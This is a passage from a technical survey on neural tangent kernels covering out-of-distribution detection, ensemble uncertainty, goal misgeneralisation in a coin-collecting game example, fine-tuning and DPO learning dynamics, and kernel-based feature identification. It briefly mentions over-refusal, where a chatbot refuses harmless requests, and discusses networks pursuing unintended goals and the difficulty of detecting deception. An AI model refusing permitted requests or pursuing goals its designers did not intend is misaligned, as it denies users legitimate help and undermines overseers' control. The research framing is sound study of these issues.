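GradPCA came first only on the pretrained ImageNet network, but it was never far behind on the others, whereas most of its rivals did badly in at least one column. Its lead on ImageNet depends on the measure. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it let through 66% of the outliers, compared with 56% for kernel PCA and 62% for Mahalanobis distance. Its performance also depended on how similar the outliers were to the training data. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, it let through 3% of texture images but 57% of the scenes in iSUN.

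Seleznova and colleagues compare networks with and without pretraining, and conclude that scores based on regular structure in familiar inputs, such as GradPCA and Mahalanobis distance, tend to work better with pretrained features. Scores based on abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, come closer to the best results when the network has not been pretrained.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. In the GradPCA experiments on ImageNet, the largest class probability, one of the simplest scores, has an AUROC of 61.7% or 71.5%, depending on the network. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, it gets 76.0% on near outliers and 85.2% on far ones. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods within either benchmark, so the published scores do not show whether GradPCA or TULiP is the better detector.

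### Novel inputs and wrong answers

A classifier can make mistakes on familiar inputs and give correct answers on unfamiliar ones. In the infinite-width limit, the variance of an ensemble's outputs doesn't depend on the labels, so it cannot identify familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless found that the uncertainty from their method, NUQLS, rose for both misclassified images and outliers. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the largest class probability across the ensemble. They used FashionMNIST as training data with MNIST as outliers, and CIFAR-10 as training data with CIFAR-100 as outliers. NUQLS separated correctly classified familiar test images from misclassified familiar ones and outliers at least as well as every other method tested, including deep ensembles.

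Part of this success probably comes from converting outputs to probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the output f changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. If the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability varies by about 0.125 when the average output is 0, but by only 0.009 when it is 4. Inputs near the decision boundary, where mistakes are common, therefore get a high score even if the networks' outputs vary no more there than elsewhere. The same effect can give a low score to an outlier with a very large output. Because wrong answers and outliers both score high, a user can't tell them apart by the score.

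A related problem is that entropy mixes uncertainty about the right model with ambiguity in the input, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) point out in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Suppose two networks both give a blurred image a probability of 50% for each of two classes. They agree completely, and more training data might not help. Now suppose one network is 99% sure of the first class and the other is 99% sure of the second. The average prediction is still 50% for each class, so its entropy is the same, even though the networks now disagree. Only a direct measure of disagreement distinguishes the two cases. TULiP's final score is an entropy, so it can mistake an ambiguous image for a novel one.

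GradPCA has the opposite limitation. It checks whether a gradient lies in the space that the class averages span, not whether it matches the correct class, so a familiar-looking image that the network misclassifies can easily pass.

### The kernel decides what counts as far

Henning and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that Bayesian inference guarantees high uncertainty away from the data only if the prior allows many different functions there. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that can represent just two functions, which differ at every input. A single noise-free observation rules out one of them and removes the uncertainty everywhere, even at inputs very unlike the observed one.

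In a Gaussian process, the kernel serves as the prior. With the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and each training input reduces the variance only nearby, so the remaining variance roughly indicates how densely the training data cover a region. Henning and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for the NNGP kernels of common networks because the prior variance differs from place to place and the kernel value between two inputs is not a function of the distance between them.

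Henning and colleagues' counterexamples are two-dimensional regression problems, where exact inference is possible. One has 20 training points in two clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the other has 50 points on two concentric rings. The Gaussian kernel gave high variance wherever there were no data. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the variance did not clearly mark the gap between the clusters, the gap between the rings or the rings' centre. Networks of finite width behaved similarly when Henning and colleagues sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method for Bayesian inference. The failure therefore can't be blamed on infinite width or on the crude approximations that larger networks require.

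A simplified version of the first problem shows how this happens. It has one noise-free training point at the centre of each cluster and uses the NNGP kernel with one hidden layer and weight and bias variances of 1. The table gives the variance before and after inference.

| Input | Gaussian kernel, before | Gaussian kernel, after | ReLU kernel, before | ReLU kernel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
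| (2, 2), a training point | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| (2, −2), off to one side | 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 1.69 |

Before training, the outputs of random ReLU networks vary less at the midpoint than at the two cluster centres. Conditioning on the two training points then removes about three quarters of the variance at the midpoint, because most functions with high probability under this kernel change gradually from one cluster to the other. If the true function does something unexpected in between, the variance gives little sign of it. The Gaussian kernel treats both unseen inputs as entirely new.

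The NTK of a ReLU network has the same two properties, so the objection also applies to ensembles trained by gradient descent. Layer normalisation after the first linear layer removes the first property but not the second, because the kernel is still not a function of the distance between inputs.

Some later results are more favourable. Wilson and colleagues trained a small network on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with no data between −2 and 2. Across this gap, the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of NUQLS's average prediction. Variational inference, a common Bayesian approximation, was overconfident on the same data. However, the example is only one-dimensional, and the standard deviation depends on γ, which the user can adjust after training.

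Supporters can also point out that NUQLS and GradPCA use the kernel of a trained network, whereas the counterexamples concern kernels fixed by the architecture before training. Seleznova and colleagues assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have gradients in different directions, and they stress that this central assumption is explicit and testable. This reply is reasonable, but the difficulty remains because training shapes the kernel to separate the labelled classes, and the training loss doesn't reward separating those classes from everything else.

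Henning and colleagues concede that their experiments are limited to low-dimensional problems. They suggest choosing architectures with better kernels. A network of Gaussian-shaped neurons, each of which responds only near its centre, did detect the gap between the clusters. They also propose a different test, because no collection of outlier datasets can cover all the ways an input can be unfamiliar. Their test would generate inputs that the network is certain about and check whether these resemble the training data.

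### Does the spread of an ensemble measure uncertainty?

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), question whether the spread between ensemble members measures uncertainty. They study random features models with more features than training examples, fitted exactly to the labels. The average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. It measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which is not what people usually mean by uncertainty, since a larger model could give the same wrong answer.

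The argument applies to only part of the variance in an ordinary deep ensemble. It considers models that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights, which corresponds to training from an output of zero, so none of their variance comes from the initial function. They differ only in their random features, and this disagreement vanishes as the width grows. A standard ensemble also has variance from its initial functions, which remains even at infinite width and does reflect how tightly the training inputs constrain the output.

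A score that finds outliers also doesn't necessarily measure uncertainty. Kobayashi and colleagues' MNIST ensemble with only kernel noise is the closest practical counterpart to the models of Dern and his co-authors. It was the weakest of the three ensembles, but it still ranked a picture of clothing as more unusual than a handwritten digit 92.4% of the time.

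## Can the kernel predict how large trained models generalise?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They took an interest in the NTK because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a standard example, a program learns a video game by trial and error, and every training level has a coin at the far end. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward, so the training data fit both goals equally well. When a new level has the coin somewhere else, where the program goes depends on how its network extrapolates.

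### A coin problem with bits

The kernel answers a simple version of this question. Suppose a network should output +1 for right and −1 for left. One input bit gives the direction of the coin and another gives the direction of the end of the level. They agree in all the training data, and the other bits are random. Any function a·coin + b·end with a + b = 1 fits the labels. Both bits are parities of degree 1 with the same eigenvalue, so a fully connected network in the kernel regime learns, on average,

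½·coin + ½·end.

When the two directions conflict, this output is zero and favours neither goal. The sign of the network's actual output then depends on its random initialisation.

The encoding can break the tie between the coin and the end of the level. If three bits give the direction of the end and one gives the direction of the coin, a bias-free two-layer ReLU network puts a weight of ¼ on each bit, so when the directions conflict it outputs 0.5 towards the end. The network also favours the end if the direction of the coin is a product of two bits. On three-bit strings, it then learns 0.68·end + 0.32·coin, with the weights set by the same ratio of eigenvalues as in the withheld-bit example.

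So the kernel favours the cue that takes up more of the input or has the lower degree, regardless of which goal the designers intended. A real game-playing program takes images as input, and its actions affect its training data, so these calculations illustrate the problem but don't predict what such a program will do.

### Reading the answer off the eigenfunctions

Participants in the 2022 SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars program proposed a general version of this calculation in the post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*. They wanted a measure of simplicity that suits neural networks. Program length doesn't, because a very short program computes parity, which networks find hard to learn. Their method has three steps:

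1. Compute the kernel matrix for the training inputs together with the test inputs of interest.
2. Write down several candidate sets of labels y, which all agree with the training labels but differ on the test inputs.
3. Treat the matrix as the covariance of a Gaussian prior and choose the candidate with the highest log-probability, −½ Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ + constant, where vᵢ and λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

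In the three-bit version of the coin problem, the sum is 3.0 for the function that always follows the end of the level and 6.4 for the one that always follows the coin, so the first is the more likely of the two. But the network learns the mixture 0.68·end + 0.32·coin, which has a sum of only 2.0 and which someone would miss by comparing only the two obvious goals.

The participants doubted that the method tells us much about alignment yet, mainly because abstract traits, such as whether a network is deceptive, are very hard to express in terms of eigenfunctions. In their one-dimensional example, most of the eigenfunctions were sine waves. Karkada and colleagues found that on natural images the eigenfunctions are roughly polynomials in the principal components. These polynomials are no closer than sine waves to concepts like "coin" or "deceptive".

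They suggested a more concrete test, which is to check whether a network treats a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. The kernel works for this test because it compares specific inputs. It can't show which algorithm a network uses to produce its outputs, so we can use it to study a trait like deception only if we can define that trait by the network's outputs on particular inputs.

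### The failed predictions

In the comments, one participant reported failed predictions. A three-layer ReLU network trained on five points had learned a curve with two unexpected bumps. The participant added test points at various heights near the bumps and calculated which heights were most likely under the prior. At one bump, a higher point was correctly more likely, but the probability kept increasing up to a height of about 3, where the network's curve had no such spike. At the other bump, the more likely point was on the wrong side of the curve. The participant suspected a mistake in the theory or the code, but nobody in the discussion identified one.

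There are at least two possible causes. First, the participant assumed that an infinitely wide network's initial output is zero, but only its average over random starts is zero, so the calculation leaves out the seed part. Second, the post's kernel formula is for a two-layer network without biases. For one-dimensional inputs, it gives zero when the inputs have opposite signs and 2|x||x′| when they have the same sign. The kernel matrix for five points then has no inverse, so the probabilities are meaningless if the code used the formula directly.

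These failures are weak evidence against the theory. A fair test would average many trained networks and use the kernel of the same architecture. When Lee and colleagues did this, the mean and variance matched the predictions.

### Transfer learning and features

A commenter on the post raised a more serious problem, that the kernel cannot explain feature learning or transfer learning. In transfer learning, a network trains on one task and then on another, usually with much less data for the second. This works well in practice, apparently because the hidden layers have learned features useful for both tasks.

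In the infinite-width limit, pretraining on a first task leaves the kernel unchanged. It changes only the function from which training on the second task starts, which replaces the random initial function in the seed part. Pretraining therefore helps only if this function is already close to the new target, and otherwise it can do harm.

Suppose a network has learned the product of three particular bits out of 30, and the new task is the negative of that product. With 100 examples, the learnability of the product is at most 100/4060, or about 0.025. In the kernel regime, the network's expected squared error is at least 0.95 if it starts from zero and at least 3.8 if it starts from the old solution. A network that has learned features can do far better, because its hidden layers already isolate the three relevant bits and only its output weights have to change.

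One participant replied that a theory of generalisation doesn't need to reproduce a network's internal features. A Bayesian learner multiplies a prior by a likelihood and has no features. If some prior led to the same predictions as a neural network, it would be a useful account of how the network generalises. The commenter answered that such a prior would probably have to explain feature learning, at least implicitly, because feature learning is part of why networks work.

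The reply is right in principle, as the 30-bit problem shows. A Bayesian learner whose prior gives equal probability to every product of three bits and to its negative has no features, but it needs only about 20 examples, like the exhaustive search described earlier. A Gaussian process with the same covariance needs thousands of examples, like any other fixed kernel that treats all the bits alike.

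The objection rules out the infinite-width NTK as a full account of generalisation, but not every account based on a prior. The NTK prior fails on such targets because it is Gaussian. A better prior would need to favour functions that depend on a few features chosen from many, as feature learning does in practice.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

The objection concerns the kernel of a randomly initialised network. A pretrained network also has an empirical NTK, which reflects the features it has already learned. If that kernel hardly changes during further training (fine-tuning), researchers can use it to predict the result.

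In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and five random training sets for each task. They turned each task into a missing-word problem by adding a short prompt. For example, the model classifies a film review by completing "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible".

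The table shows the average accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent and of regression on the pretrained model's kernel, both with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
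| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning can match the kernel's accuracy without following the kernel, since two methods can solve a task in different ways. Malladi and colleagues therefore also checked whether the fine-tuned model stayed close to its linear approximation around the pretrained weights, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning met all the criteria for kernel behaviour on 8.

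They chose the thresholds by hand, and some are lenient. The linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel passed if the average relative change in its entries was less than 2, where an entry that triples has changed by 2.

Of the two kinds of test, only kernel regression predicts the fine-tuned model's accuracy, because it uses just the pretrained weights and the training labels. The linear approximation uses the weights after fine-tuning, so it describes a run that has already happened.

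Without a prompt, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel reached 16 percentage points on tasks where it was only 3 points with one. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem: if pretrained models' error on the prompted task approaches zero as they get wider, even before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning needs to change the model only slightly and follows the kernel. They suggest that the tasks that failed had unnatural prompts. The question-type prompt was just a colon, and the answer "Maybe" made some of the sentence pairs ungrammatical. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results.

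Most language models are trained with Adam, so the theory has to account for it. Early in training, Adam roughly uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The corresponding kernel is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), which is not symmetric in x and x′. The theory covers only this early stage.

The kernel also helps explain why LoRA works. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing each weight matrix W and training a correction BA with far fewer parameters, where B starts random and A starts at zero. The gradient with respect to A is then a random projection of the gradient with respect to W. Random projections roughly preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

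These results are the best evidence here that a kernel can predict how a pretrained model will behave after more training. But they come from one small model, short classification tasks and test examples similar to the training examples. Testing the coin problem requires examples in which two cues conflict, and good average accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show that the kernel would get those right.

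### How training on one answer changes others

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one answer also changes the probability of answers that it never trained on. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse these changes with the one-step formula. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities π. After a small training step on x′, the log-probabilities at another input x change by approximately

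Δ log π(x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′).

G is the error at x′, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. K is the empirical NTK, here a matrix with a row and a column for each token. It turns that error into changes in the logits at x. A turns these into changes in log-probability by subtracting from each their average weighted by the current probabilities.

They tested the analysis on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, and they tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. When the models trained on good answers:

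- The probability of the training answers rose throughout.
- Paraphrases of these answers became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to their similarity to the training answers, and the later fall to the fact that all the probabilities must sum to one.
- Random sequences of words became less likely from the start.
- The correct answer to a different training question became steadily more likely as an answer to the current one.

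The last result suggests how fine-tuning could cause some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiment tracked probabilities and didn't trace actual hallucinations back to training examples.

### The squeezing effect

Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After long training, even the preferred answers often become less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer makes the most likely answer more likely and almost all others less likely.

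The table shows one such step for a model with four possible answers. The logits are independent, so K is the identity matrix, and the learning rate is 1.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80.3% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The step lowers the probability of the rejected answer by less than one percentage point but raises that of the most likely answer by ten. If people prefer the third answer, the step has made that answer less likely.

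In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, while the total log-probability of the model's own top choice for each token rose from −113 to −63. This pattern fits the squeezing effect, but the table leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. At the first token, both answers follow the same prompt, so K and the predicted probabilities are the same for both. The terms that cause squeezing then cancel, leaving a push up on one token and an equal push down on the other. In the one-step formula, squeezing can therefore arise only at later tokens, where the two answers have different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland say the effect is more complicated in practice and leave a detailed analysis to future work.

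Their remedy tests the theory, because it follows from the analysis and seems counterintuitive. They first trained models on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, and then applied DPO as usual. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting answers over those from the standard procedure 69% of the time, and Claude chose them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both had chosen the standard procedure's answers slightly more often.

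These experiments give weaker support for the kernel itself. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. On MNIST, Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel directly and found that its size changed a lot, although the ranking of the digits by influence was generally stable after the early epochs. For language models, the full kernel takes too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound on its size from the changes in probability during training. This estimate can't predict the changes that the kernel is supposed to explain, because it is calculated from them.

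### Later work on side effects

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other unintended effects of fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) addresses over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses harmless requests. It uses the one-step formula to quantify how training on one prompt would change the response to another. To keep the calculation manageable, it approximates the kernel and considers only the first token of the response. Using only the first token is sensible for refusals that open with a stock phrase, but it misses changes later in the response.

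Two other papers propose causes for the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models*, study models that take both images and text. They attribute the effect to rejected answers that are too obviously wrong, which still produce large gradients when the loss is already negligible. Their remedy starts with a gentler training stage that includes some negative examples at low weight.

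*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on its own answers. It uses a simplified model to derive a score that identifies harmful tokens before the weights change. This score applies only to the next update. Predicting the result of thousands of updates also requires knowing how the kernel will change.

### Finding features in a trained network

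The empirical NTK can also help researchers study what a trained network has learned. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to each input, and so does a feature such as "this sentence contains a past-tense verb". Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the leading eigenvectors match known features. Lin compared a single eigenvector with a single feature by taking the cosine between their lists of numbers. To compare a group of eigenvectors with a group of features, Lin summed the squared inner products between orthonormal bases for the two groups, which gives the number of dimensions if they match perfectly.

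The first test used a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and the activation function z². It learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, keeping only the remainder after division by 29. Researchers already knew that such a network learns to compute sine and cosine waves of a and of b in its first layer, and to combine them into waves of a + b and a − b in its second. Each of these four families of waves has 28 dimensions.

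The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two clear blocks of 56. The first block matched the waves of a and b, with a score of 27.5 out of 28 for a. The second matched the waves of a + b and a − b, with 26.5 for a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

This match is not specific to waves, because the 28 waves in the variable a span every function of a that averages to zero. The score would be the same if the network used some different set of functions of a. The first block was also present before training. Lin suggests that the kernel at initialisation might have predicted the network's use of these features, but that kernel could not have singled out waves.

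The second block is better evidence. Its match with a + b was small at the start and rose fastest around the time the network suddenly began to answer new problems correctly. That match could reflect the labels, which depend only on a + b. But the labels can't explain the match with a − b, an intermediate quantity that they don't contain.

The second test used a one-layer Transformer on the same task. This network uses waves of only a few frequencies, which differ between random starts. The main run used two frequencies, and the five leading eigenvectors in several layers matched the corresponding waves with scores of about 3.9 out of 4, compared with about 0.15 for random vectors. Since two frequencies span only a small part of the possible functions, this result does show that the eigenvectors pick out the waves the network uses. However, Lin computed the eigenvectors from the trained network's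 kernel, so they describe waves the network had already learned rather than predicting which ones it would learn.

The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, on passages from a collection of short stories. Storing all the gradients for a model of this kind would take too much memory, which Lin estimates at 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs. The method instead finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel matrix, without storing the matrix. These eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the model's activations did.

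All three tests compare the eigenvectors with features listed in advance. An eigenvector that matches nothing on the list could be noise or an unfamiliar concept, and the score can't distinguish them. A match in the language model also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, because there is no known algorithm to check the match against.

Researchers could apply the method to a trained coin-seeking program by computing eigenvectors on levels where the coin is not at the end. If a leading eigenvector tracked the coin's position, the network would at least be sensitive to it. But running the program on those levels would show more directly which goal it pursues.
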